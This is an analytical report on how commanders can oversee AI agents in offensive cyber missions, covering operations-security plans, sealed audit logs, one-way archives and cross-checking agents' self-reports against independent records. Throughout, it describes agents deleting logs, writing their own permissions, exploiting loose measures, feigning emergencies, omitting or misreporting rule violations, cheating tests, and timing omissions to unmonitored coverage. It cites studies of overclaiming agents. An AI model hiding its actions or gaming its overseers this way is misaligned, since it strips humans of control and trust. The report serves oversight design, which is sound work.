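Commanders write plans for people who can fill in the gaps. A measure such as "minimize traces on adversary systems" may be adequate for a human team that knows what its commander would want, but an agent could cite it to justify almost any deletion.

In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, reviewing every session with log suppression took about 1,000 hours, and only 0.13% of the alerts were real. The figures below are for a narrower check, in which reviewers look only at log suppression that the plan does not permit.

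| Plan | Innocent sessions flagged | Bad sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,199 | 7 | 0.6% | 201 hours |
| Moderate | 180 | 4 | 2.2% | 31 hours |
| Broad | 6 | 1 | 14% | 70 minutes |

The broad plan produces the best alerts and the least work, but it misses nine of the ten bad sessions. A command that judged the check by its false alarms would therefore tend to choose a plan that permits nearly everything.

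Planners can do better by giving the agent its own annex with limits that a program can check, such as a list of hosts, a maximum delay and the types of file the agent may remove. The Department of Defense regards the people who plan and execute a mission as the best judges of what information is critical, and they are probably also the best judges of how much erasing the work requires. Before using the annex, overseers could test it by inserting twenty forbidden acts of concealment into the records of an exercise and counting how many fall within its limits. If fifteen did, the commander would know that the limits were too loose.

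All of this takes staff time, which may be short in a crisis. The Joint Chiefs consider coordination of the OPSEC plan even more crucial in crisis planning than in ordinary planning, but they do not suggest how staff could find the extra time.

### Improvisation

No plan covers everything an agent might meet in an enemy network. Suppose the adversary installs a new monitoring tool an hour after the agent arrives. The agent can stay quiet to avoid detection, which nobody approved, or follow the plan and get caught. An overseer who punished every departure from the plan would have an agent that followed it even when doing so made the mission fail.

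Doctrine allows for exceptional circumstances, but the commander decides when they apply. An agent needs a working link to ask the commander, and the agents planned under ECHOTRIBBLE are meant to work even on systems with no outside connection. AgentSpec, a rule enforcer, has four responses when an agent breaks a rule: ask the user, have the model re-examine its decision, carry out a preset action, or stop. Without a link, AgentSpec cannot ask the user, and re-examination relies on the same model whose conduct is in question, which leaves only preset actions and stopping.

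Planners can make the preset actions fairly good by approving a small set of emergency measures that the agent may use without asking, and favoring those that overseers can reverse. For example, the agent can stay silent for a few hours and report later, or encrypt its log with a key that the operator holds instead of erasing it. The agent should record its reason at the time and report it at the next contact. Overseers can then treat the emergency as one that the plan didn't list but that may have justified the concealment, with the evidence still intact.

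Sometimes investigators are about to seize the machine, and only erasure can keep its contents from them. The commander has to decide before the mission whether the agent may erase itself in that case. If it may, its overseers will occasionally receive reports of emergencies that they cannot check, and an agent that wanted to destroy evidence would have a strong reason to report one.

### An agent that writes its own permission

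A busy staff may well ask an AI agent to draft the OPSEC plan, perhaps the same agent that will carry it out. Suppose one of the draft's forty measures lets the agent reduce logging "on any system at risk of compromise". The commander reads the plan late at night and signs it. When the agent later reduces logging on its own command server, it cites that measure and the commander's approval.

Developers already let models write restrictions for agents. *Progent*, for example, includes prompts that ask a language model to decide whether the result of a tool call requires new restrictions and, if so, to update them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that the update may loosen the restrictions if an attacker has planted instructions in the result. An agent in an enemy network reads data that the enemy controls, so the enemy might be able to widen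 the agent's permissions this way.

It is safer to let a model propose measures but never approve or change them. The people who approve a draft should be able to see which model wrote each measure, and a separate team should look for measures that would apply to the command's own systems. In this example, the checker would also catch the thinned log by asking about collectors, provided the intelligence staff had written the list of collectors without the agent's help.

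An agent can also supply a false justification for an action without changing the plan. It could act first and then pick whichever of the forty measures fitted best. Overseers can make this harder by requiring the agent to name the measure before it acts, in a record that it cannot alter. They should also fill in as many of the six items as they can from sources other than the agent. A clock on the command server can supply the time of a change to its log, and the intelligence staff can confirm whether they had warned of interception. The agent would then have to commit to a claim before it knew what its overseers could check. These steps help little with actions deep in an enemy network, where the agent may be the only source for most of the six items.

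### Approved steps with an unapproved result

Every action can match the plan even when no commander would approve the sequence as a whole. Suppose the logistics plan were looser, and permitted the agent to delay reports and to remove its traces without waiting for the operator to confirm receiving its log. The agent delays a report, removes its traces from one host, moves to another under its cover identity and removes its traces there too. Each step matches the plan. But if the copies of the agent's log were waiting in the delayed report, and a fault then destroys the agent, nobody on its own side will ever know what it did in those hours.

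Planners are supposed to look for interactions between countermeasures because the Joint Chiefs of Staff worry that measures may together reveal something to the adversary. The same analysis could also cover what the measures together hide from friendly monitors. Checking every combination would soon become impractical, since an agent with ten measures could combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways.

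It is easier to state the result that must never occur and check the whole session for it. The plan could require that at least one record of the agent's actions always exists outside the agent and within the operator's reach, or it could limit any period without such a record to a set number of hours. AgentSpec rules can take account of the agent's earlier actions in a run, so a similar enforcer could refuse an erasure that would destroy the last copy. In the example above, it would block the first removal of traces until the delayed report had gone out. Such a rule may conflict with the mission, because an agent under threat of discovery might have to choose between sending its log and staying hidden. It is better to consider that choice during planning, while somebody can still decide how much ignorance of the agent's actions is acceptable.

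This works only for bad results that somebody has thought of, but a single bad result is easier to foresee than the thousand or so combinations that might lead to it.

### Checkers without clearance

The inspector may not have permission to read the plan. Under Defense Department guidance on marking operations security information, critical information lists and OPSEC planning, for example, may need controlled handling even when unclassified. A plan for an offensive cyber mission would almost certainly be classified, and the cover plan might be more tightly restricted than the rest. An inspector without access to the cover plan would see an agent using a false identity but could not tell whether anyone had approved it.

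A cleared person, or a program on the classified network, could do the comparison and release only the outcome. Friendly network defenders might learn that an approved measure explains some encrypted traffic, along with the measure's reference number and expiry time, but nothing else about the mission. If the traffic continued past the expiry time, they could report it.

The defenders would then have to trust whoever did the comparison. That is reasonable if the cleared checker works for an inspector general or another office outside the operation. If only the mission's own staff have clearance, the people who wrote the plan will also decide whether the agent followed it, and if a commander had approved hiding something from another overseer, they would report that the agent's action matched the plan. The command can prevent at least the ordinary form of this problem by clearing an outside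 checker before the mission starts. Clearing one afterwards will be much harder, when the staff may have their own reasons for limiting who has access.

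## When monitoring data on one's own agent helps the enemy

A commander might accept an operations security plan and let someone check the agent against it, but still object to the data the check requires. Telemetry, the data that an agent or its host sends or stores about what the agent is doing, can endanger the mission because the enemy may notice any report the agent sends and may steal any log it keeps.

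The argument for less oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Telemetry emits or stores signs of the agent's activity.
2. Adversaries can collect those signs.
3. If they do, they endanger the mission and the people who depend on it.
4. So the agent should produce less telemetry.

The Army reportedly wants ECHOTRIBBLE agents that report back as little as possible, which fits this reasoning. Its premises are true often enough to take seriously, but its conclusion is ambiguous, because "less telemetry" could mean fewer transmissions or no record at all.

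### When monitoring exposed its owners

In November 2017 Strava, whose app records people's runs and bicycle rides, published a map of its users' combined routes. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map showed military bases. Few local people used the app in places such as Afghanistan and Syria, so soldiers' exercise routes stood out and together traced the bases' layouts, though no single run revealed much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in 2016 that officers could no longer tell which harmless item would become revealing when combined with others.

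In August 2018 the Defense Department barred its personnel from using geolocation features on government or personal devices in operational areas. Commanders could authorize exceptions after weighing the risk, so the department could still track its own forces.

The third premise has stronger support from the Second World War. German submarine headquarters directed its boats by radio and expected them to report sightings and positions. Allied ships and shore stations took bearings on the transmissions, and codebreakers read many of the messages. A submarine's reports to its own side helped the Allies route convoys around it and sometimes sink it.

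Navies limit this danger through emission control, which means restricting the signals a ship gives off. The Joint Chiefs list it beside burst transmission, landlines, couriers, flashing lights and flag hoists, all of which still carry a message. Silence need not end the record either. German submarine commanders kept war diaries on board, and headquarters read them when the boats came home. (Many boats did not come home, which is the weakness of any record that stays with the thing it describes.)

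An enemy can also steal stored data or take over monitoring equipment. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed a 2004–2005 intrusion at Vodafone Greece in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The company's telephone switches contained software for lawful interception, which copies calls for the police. Intruders secretly activated it and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

But the intruders also benefited from poor records. They hid their software from the switches' own logs, and Vodafone had not bought the system operators normally use to manage taps. During the investigation, the company wiped access logs in an upgrade and destroyed old visitor books. The case is as good a reason to keep logs of who uses an interception system as it is to guard the system closely.

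In the Salt Typhoon intrusions, hackers whom the US government links to China broke into several American telecommunications companies. China denies involvement. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had taken call records, some private communications, and information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service might use that last kind of data to learn which of its people the police are watching.

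A log archive covering many AI missions would be similarly valuable to the adversary. In the logistics mission, the command server's log records who entered the adversary's network and what they were after. The earlier cases did not involve AI agents, and they show that monitoring can expose the side doing it, but not how often this happens.

### What the premises support

The premises are about data the enemy can collect. They give a commander reason to change when overseers receive that data, where they keep it and what form it takes. They justify having no record only if nobody can keep one safely. Overseers can usually keep one safely on a friendly command server, though they may not be able to on an enemy computer.

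Doctrine also requires planners to weigh the drawbacks of concealment. The Joint Chiefs call a countermeasure inappropriate if it harms the mission more than the adversary could. They mention time, resources, personnel and interference with operations, and a commander could reasonably add the loss of control over an agent. The enemy may also notice the change when an agent suddenly goes quiet.

Four tests help an overseer judge a measure that someone defends on these grounds:

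- Does it cut transmission, or the record?
- Does it delay the data, or delete it?
- Was there an alternative that revealed less to the enemy and kept more for the overseer?
- Who decided?

| Measure | Transmission or record | Delay or delete | Alternative | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a report for six hours | Transmission | Delay | Perhaps a shorter message | The commander, if the plan allows it |
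| Thinning the log on the command server | Record | Delete | Encrypting it, or moving it to a protected archive | The agent |
| Erasing the host's log after the operator confirms receiving a copy | One copy of the record | Delete | None needed | The commander |
| Erasing the host before any copy has left | Record | Delete | Depends on the link and the time left | The commander in advance, or the agent in an emergency |

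The thinned log does badly on every test. A bad result on only one test should carry less weight, since an agent that decided alone in an emergency may have decided well. The second test can also mislead. If an agent postpones its report until it has left a machine that investigators are about to seize, the delay may have the same effect as deleting the data. Overseers should therefore ask how likely the data was to reach them.

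### Sealed logs

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a computer that an attacker might later control. For a military agent, that attacker could be the agent itself or an enemy who seizes the host.

Their design uses a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and recovering the data from the fingerprint is impractical. Before the mission, the logging program and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A₀. In slightly simplified form, the program handles entry j in four steps.

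1. It derives an encryption key, Kⱼ = H("encrypt", Aⱼ), and uses it to encrypt the entry, which gives Cⱼ.
2. It links the entry to everything before it: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ). These links form a hash chain.
3. It seals the link: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a tag that only somebody with the key can compute.
4. It makes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("next", Aⱼ), then destroys Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

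Suppose entry 40 records the break-in at the civilian firm, and the agent decides at entry 60 to hide it. By then the program holds only A₆₀. The agent cannot recover A₄₀ from A₆₀, so it can neither read entry 40 nor forge a new seal for it. If the agent changes the entry anyway, an inspector who starts from A₀ can recompute every key and will find that the entry's seal is wrong. If the agent deletes entries 40 to 59, entry 60 will not link to entry 39.

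Schneier and Kelsey's full design also marks who may read each entry. The trusted machine can then give an inspector the keys to some entries and withhold others, which would help when the inspector has clearance for only part of a mission.

The storage cost is small. With 32-byte fingerprints, the link and the seal add 64 bytes to an entry, or 640 kilobytes to a log of 10,000 entries. The failure points matter more:

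- The seal protects an entry only once the program has written it. If the agent writes its own log, it can seal a lie. A separate program should record the agent's commands, although an agent skilled at taking over computers may be able to take over that program too.
- Someone can cut off the end of the log and stop. A log that ends at entry 39 looks as though the machine crashed. The agent's occasional reports should therefore carry the latest entry number and seal, which take up very little space.
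- The program has to destroy the old keys. If it keeps A₀, the agent can rewrite everything.
- A seal reveals tampering but cannot bring back a log that somebody has destroyed.

### Other ways to protect the data

Public-key encryption removes the need to put a secret starting key on the host. The host holds a public key, which can only encrypt, and the operator holds the matching private key, which can decrypt. For each entry, the logging program generates a random key, encrypts the entry with it, encrypts the random key with the operator's public key, and wipes the unencrypted key. After that, neither the agent nor an enemy who seizes the machine can read the entry. The operator can still read it because only the operator has the private key, and this gets around the limit on what two observers of the same channel can learn.

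But anyone who finds the public key can add false entries, so the log still needs seals. If the enemy steals the private key, it can read every log it has copied. If it finds the same public key on two computers, it can link two missions, so each mission should have its own key. An unexplained encrypted file may also alarm an investigator, even one who can't read it.

Delayed delivery reduces the number of transmissions. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of giving the agent away, independently of the others. Over ten days, an agent that reported every hour would have a 91% chance of discovery, and one that reported every 12 hours would have an 18% chance. The real difference would be smaller if longer reports were easier to notice. But if the agent did something forbidden at a random moment, the operator would learn of it after six hours on average, instead of half an hour. For some missions,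 six hours is too long, because the harm would be over before anyone could stop it.

One-way links protect the copies on the friendly side. A data diode physically lets data travel in only one direction, for example by having a light source at one end of a fiber and only a light sensor at the other. If a data diode connects the command server to a separate archive, the server can send log entries in, but an agent on the server cannot alter the archived entries through the link. An intruder on the server cannot read the archive through the link either, which addresses part of the Salt Typhoon problem.

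The archive cannot send anything back, so it cannot trigger a resend when an entry is lost. Sending each entry three times would reduce a 1% loss rate to one in a million, if losses were independent. A diode also cannot stop an agent from failing to send an entry, and someone still has to control other access to the archive.

### An agent that erases itself on a hostile machine

These methods work best on friendly equipment. On an enemy computer, the agent may have to choose between sending its log, leaving an encrypted log behind, and erasing everything. Sending the log might expose the agent, while leaving it would show investigators that somebody had been there. Erasing everything would remove evidence that the overseers need as well as evidence that the enemy could use.

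The conflict is less severe if the overseers accept a much shorter record. Suppose the agent contacted 200 systems. A list with four bytes for each address, four for the time and one for the type of action would take 1,800 bytes, about as much as 300 words of plain text. The commander would not learn what the agent did on each machine, but would see if an address on the list belonged to a civilian firm. Sending only the latest seal would give the enemy even less to detect, but if the log is then lost, the seal proves only that a log existed.

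The case for less telemetry is strongest when no message can leave the host, either because it has no outside connection or because investigators are already at work on it. A commander could then reasonably let the agent erase its records without keeping a copy, but should give it less freedom, for example by confining it to named hosts and forbidding it to pass through anyone else's network. Overseers should treat the agent's account as unconfirmed and should not grant it wider powers on the basis of a mission that left nothing to inspect.

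Erasure may also protect less than it seems to, because the adversary may have recorded traffic elsewhere on its network or backed up the host the night before. The adversary would then know more about what the agent did than the agent's own commander does.

### How monitoring protects secrets

Military forces monitor their own communications to keep secrets, so monitoring can protect secrecy as well as weaken it. The Joint Chiefs list the results of this monitoring among the main sources of feedback on whether countermeasures work. A command that stopped monitoring its own agent would find it harder to notice that the agent was leaving traces the enemy could find.

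In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force reported on the loss that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of the report in 2020. According to the task force, an employee had stolen the data in the spring of 2016 from a mission system that lacked user activity monitoring and robust server auditing, so the agency did not realize the data was gone until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that the CIA might still not have known if the employee had quietly given the tools to a foreign state.

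The task force estimated that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The width of that range suggests how little the surviving records could establish. Prosecutors later said that the employee, Joshua Schulte, had deleted log files to hide what he had done. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024.

Vault 7 involved a human insider on a friendly network, so it bears directly on the command server, where the tools, logs and plans for an AI agent's missions would probably be. Reducing logging on that server for the sake of secrecy would recreate one of the conditions that allowed the CIA's secrets to leak. The case doesn't help a commander decide whether to keep a log on an enemy machine.

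### US rules for classified networks

The US government already requires agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks. Executive Order 13587, issued in October 2011 after a series of WikiLeaks disclosures, set up a program against insider threats, and minimum standards issued in 2012 included the monitoring requirement. Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such networks, defines this monitoring as the ability to observe and record an individual's actions on any device with access to government information. Agencies must be able to capture keystrokes, the content of applications such as email, images of the screen and copies of files.

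These rules were aimed at people. An AI agent may never use a keyboard or screen, so a system could meet the rules' technical requirements and still miss the commands that matter. But the rules' purpose, detecting misuse by someone with legitimate access, applies fairly easily to an agent.

The standards in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, fit agents better. They include a measure for proving that an individual, or a process acting for one, took a particular action. Other measures protect logs from alteration or deletion and store copies on a physically separate system. The government also uses this catalog for its national security systems, although the measures that apply vary by system.

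Both sets of rules concern the government's own systems. In the logistics mission they could cover the command server, so cutting down its log might break the monitoring rules as well as the OPSEC plan. Neither set specifies how much a commander should record on the adversary's host.

### What AI developers can see

The model's developer is also a friendly monitor, but the companies that supply the Defense Department have described very different levels of visibility into classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the department's newer name, describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers that screen for forbidden uses. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.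 OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

That could give OpenAI a good view of its models, but an agent can hide things from its commander without crossing any of those three lines. OpenAI also doesn't say which logs it keeps, for how long, or whether its researchers can read a model's reasoning.

The contracts do not settle the matter. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

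Even the status of a released document can be uncertain. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a contract clause that sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the clause came from a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

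Anthropic said in a court filing that once the Pentagon deploys its model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). The company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran, The Intercept reports. Anthropic had a legal interest in showing that it could not interfere with military operations. But if the filing is accurate, the company would not notice a model deceiving its operator on a classified network unless somebody told it.

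The filing was part of a dispute over who may limit military use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Military officials thought the law was a sufficient limit without added company rules, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operational decisions.

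Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026). The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that it might collect far more than anyone intended if used for mass surveillance. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help with an orderly departure if the two sides could not agree.

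The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split. In August 2026 Lin set aside one designation because that law covers only adversaries who commit sabotage or subversion. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized. Anthropic disagrees and is considering a further appeal.

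Most of this dispute concerns control, which a company can have without being able to monitor anything. Anthropic says it could not see how the military used Claude, although it had trained Claude to refuse some tasks. A developer could also have a log it may read but no power to stop the model. That arrangement would answer the Pentagon's complaint about a veto, but it might create another legal problem, because the law that the appeals court applied also lists extracting data among the things a risky supplier might do. The court was not ruling on monitoring, but a developer would be wise to get written permission before its model sent it any records.

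A developer's copy of a military log is one more copy for the enemy to steal, and the cleared staff who can read it might leak it. The developer can still keep a copy, because storing it in a classified cloud reduces the risk of theft, and giving staff access only to the entries they need reduces the risk of leaks.

The number of developers involved is growing. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). OpenAI says it asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI developer, but the released contracts do not show whether the others have them. In May, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) were also working out how to put commercial models on their most secret networks, according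 to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. OpenAI's agreement does not cover the NSA, so the company would need a new one to work with the agency, and that could change what OpenAI is allowed to see.

Developers may see less of models that the military adapts for itself. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train special versions on classified data, with company staff given access only in rare cases and only with clearance. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September officials were describing early deployments of military-tuned models and preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

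Even OpenAI's arrangement depends on the model running in its cloud. An agent that runs by itself on an enemy computer is out of the cloud's reach, and OpenAI says it does not put its models on edge devices, which run models locally in the field. A developer could still help after such a mission if its cleared researchers were allowed to read a sealed log that the agent brought back. An inspector should hold a separate copy, because a log that showed a model deceiving its commander would embarrass the developer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

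## What the agent tells a cleared overseer, compared with independent records

An agent can hide its actions from the enemy and still report all of them to a cleared overseer. In the logistics mission, it could describe each trace it removed and each report it delayed over an encrypted link, and the adversary would learn at most that somebody had sent a message. An agent that wants to keep something from that overseer cannot give a full account without revealing it. Overseers can therefore ask the agent what it hid and why, but because it may lie, they also have to compare its answer with records it did not write.

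### Red teams and trusted agents

Cyber red teams in the US military already hide from their own side's defenders and account for it to someone else. They play the enemy by attacking friendly networks, with permission, so that commanders can learn how well the networks hold up. They hide because the test would be worth little if the defenders knew what was coming.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets the rules for these teams. The National Security Agency certifies them, and US Cyber Command accredits them and tracks their activities. While a team assesses a live network, only the people designated as its "trusted agents" know its specific actions. They first sign a non-disclosure agreement, and without authorization they may not disclose the team's targets, methods or network addresses, or when active operations begin and end.

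The teams also have to report their activity so that others can tell it apart from a real attack. The military calls this deconfliction. If a defender sees somebody scanning a server, a trusted agent who knows what the team is doing can find out whether the scan is the team's or an intruder's. At the end, the team describes in detail the weaknesses it found, the methods it used and the effects it had.

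Such an account is easier to check if the team kept a log. The NSA's rules for its Cyber Defense Exercise (2016) distinguish active attacks, which interact directly with the defenders' machines, from passive ones, such as capturing network traffic. An AI agent's log should cover both, because passive eavesdropping may leave nothing in anyone else's records. Someone outside the team should also hold the data. The *Cyber Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test command, lists delivering the test data to the Pentagon's testing office among the steps after a test.

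A red team works on a friendly network, where the defenders keep their own records, and its members can lose their careers for lying. Neither is true of an AI agent on an enemy server. But a command could copy the basic arrangement, in which a few named people are allowed to know everything the agent does and the agent must give them a complete account.

### Asking for the list and checking it

For an AI agent, the procedure could have five steps.

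1. Before the mission, the commander names the people who may ask for a full account, and the agent's instructions identify them.
2. At agreed times, the agent sends them a list of every concealment action, with the time, the system, whom it was hiding from and why. It also lists every system it contacted.
3. The overseers store the list where the agent cannot change it, before they reveal anything about their own records.
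4. They compare the list with those records, such as the command server's history of changes, network traffic captured on the friendly side, and intelligence from other sources.
5. They ask the agent about any difference.

An action that appears in both the agent's list and the independent records can go to whoever checks it against the operations security plan. If an action appears only in the records, the agent did not disclose it. If it appears only on the list, the records may have a gap or the agent may not have done what it claimed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have attached a handbook to an email that had no attachment. The comparison can also protect the mission, because a military agent that wrongly believed it had removed its traces would leave evidence for the enemy.

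The agent should describe its actions and let the overseers decide which ones broke a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified the final reports that agents wrote after breaking rules. One model, gpt-oss-120b, omitted the violation in 1 report in 20, falsely reported compliance in 7 in 20, and described what it had done without calling it a violation in 9 in 20. An overseer who has the rules can use this last group to identify violations. Models that broke rules more often also tended to disclose it less often, and those are the models whose reports an overseer most needs.

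In the logistics mission, suppose the agent lists its encrypted bursts, the traces it removed, its cover identity and the delayed report, but leaves out the change to the log and the civilian firm. The command server's change history shows that somebody lowered the log's level of detail, so the overseers find that omission at once. They probably have no such record of the civilian firm, unless the agent happened to send a report from inside the firm's network and the server logged the firm's address.

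### How much the records have to cover

Suppose independent records cover a random 30% of the agent's actions and the agent cannot tell which. Each omission then has a 70% chance of escaping notice. If c is the share of actions covered and n is the number of omissions, the chance that all of them escape is:

(1 − c)ⁿ

Five omissions all escape with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.17, and ten with probability 0.03.

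| Share of actions covered | One omission escapes | All five escape | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

One mismatch is enough to show the overseers that the account is incomplete, so records of a fairly small share of the agent's actions are usually enough to catch an agent that omits things often. A single omission, like the one about the civilian firm, is harder to catch. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the overseers would need records of 95% of the agent's actions.

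The formula also assumes that each omission is discovered independently of the others. If the records cover 30% of hosts and all five omissions concern the same host, the probability that all five go undetected is 0.70. Reviewers also miss some mismatches. If they recognize only 80% of those the records reveal, 30% coverage is equivalent to 24%, and the probability that five independent omissions all go undetected is 0.25.

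The result changes if the agent can predict what the records will cover, because it can then report all of that truthfully and omit whatever it likes from the rest. The overseers catch none of its omissions, however many there are, and trust it more because its account matches the records perfectly.

On a real mission, a capable agent could probably predict the coverage, because the command server might record everything and the enemy's hosts almost nothing. An average of 30% across the two would mean very little.

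If overseers have records of everything on their own side but time to check only 30%, they should choose the 30% at random after the agent has submitted its list. Even an agent that knew about every sensor could not predict which records they will check. On the enemy's side, overseers need sources the agent doesn't know about, such as another unit's intercepts or a computer recovered later, and these may not exist for a particular mission.

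If the agent's own log is the only record, the coverage is zero. Comparing the list with that log tests only whether the agent's two accounts agree. Sealing the log keeps the agent from changing its account later, but the first version may already be false.

### Mismatches without a motive

Agents' reports often disagree with the record, even when the agents have no reason to hide anything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the tool records to see which files each had opened. Nobody pressed the agents to lie, and the files were small enough for every model to handle. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

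That makes 622 misleading reports, or about 55% of all runs. If a military agent's reports were as unreliable, a misleading report would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.8, even if agents hiding something always gave one. Concealment actions are probably easier to keep track of than a large set of files, so a military agent might give fewer misleading reports. But overseers still cannot treat every mismatch as a lie. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies false reports of completed work, likewise counts them as mismatches, not as evidence of intentional deception.

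Other studies show agents leaving out things they had noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a program could load a planted file in place of a genuine one with the same name. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. A separate history of the file system showed that it had. The files left at the end were less reliable because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the evidence.

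In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents cheated by writing code to pass a test that conflicted with the code's specification. How much they then told the user varied widely by model. Ignorance would explain very few of the silences, because two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognized the conflict in 454 of 467 cases.

Overseers can look for signs that an agent forgot something by checking what its omissions have in common. Suppose the records show 100 actions, 10 of which were forbidden, and the agent left out three. If it had forgotten three at random, the chance that all three were forbidden would be:

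(10 × 9 × 8) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 1 in 1,350

Forgetting is not quite random, though. The software around an agent often compresses older text to make room for new, so by the end of a mission the agent may have no record of what it did at the start. A forbidden action may have been a brief detour early on, which a summary is likely to omit. The overseers should save the text the agent had when it wrote its report. If that text no longer mentioned the break-in at the civilian firm, the agent could hardly have reported it.

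### Asking again, more specifically

A model may have information and still not mention it. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 logs of an agent's work to the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, a query had never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing results, then fill in a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70% of cases, it declared that nothing was unresolved. The records that did state the gap all accompanied answers that had already mentioned it, so the records revealed no gaps that the answers had left out.

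But when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any results were missing, it said yes for all 110 logs he tried. Every one of those logs had a gap, so we can't tell from this check how often the model would wrongly say yes about a complete log. The model was also describing work it had not done itself, and had nothing to hide. Still, the difference between 30% and 100% is a good reason to ask specific questions after an open request for a list, such as "Did you connect to any system outside the adversary's network?"

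The overseers should ask the agent the same questions about every host, including ones they have no records for. If they asked only about hosts where they had evidence, the agent would learn which ones those were. An agent that forgot something can correct its list when it answers. If an agent denies an action that the records show, it has given a false answer to a direct question, which is much harder to explain as an omission from a short summary.

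Asking the agent specific questions about mismatches could produce much stronger evidence. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 10 of them bad, the list disagrees with the records in 8 of the bad sessions and 20% of the innocent ones. Only 0.4% of the mismatches are then real cases. Suppose also that, when questioned, the agent corrects itself in 95% of the innocent mismatches. Of the 8 bad ones, it persists in 6 and admits what it did, later than it should have, in the other 2. That leaves 106 denials, of which about 6% are real cases. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 for a mismatch to 60 for a denial. These rates are guesses, and the result depends most on the 95%.

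Asking an agent before the mission whether it would hide things is a poor substitute for checking its reports against independent records. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave, given abstract descriptions of situations, with what they did. There was almost no correlation (0.04), and the models understated their harmful behavior.

### Training a model to confess

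Developers are also trying to make a model's account of itself more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts and judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that admits to cheating is therefore rewarded for the admission and keeps the reward it got by cheating.

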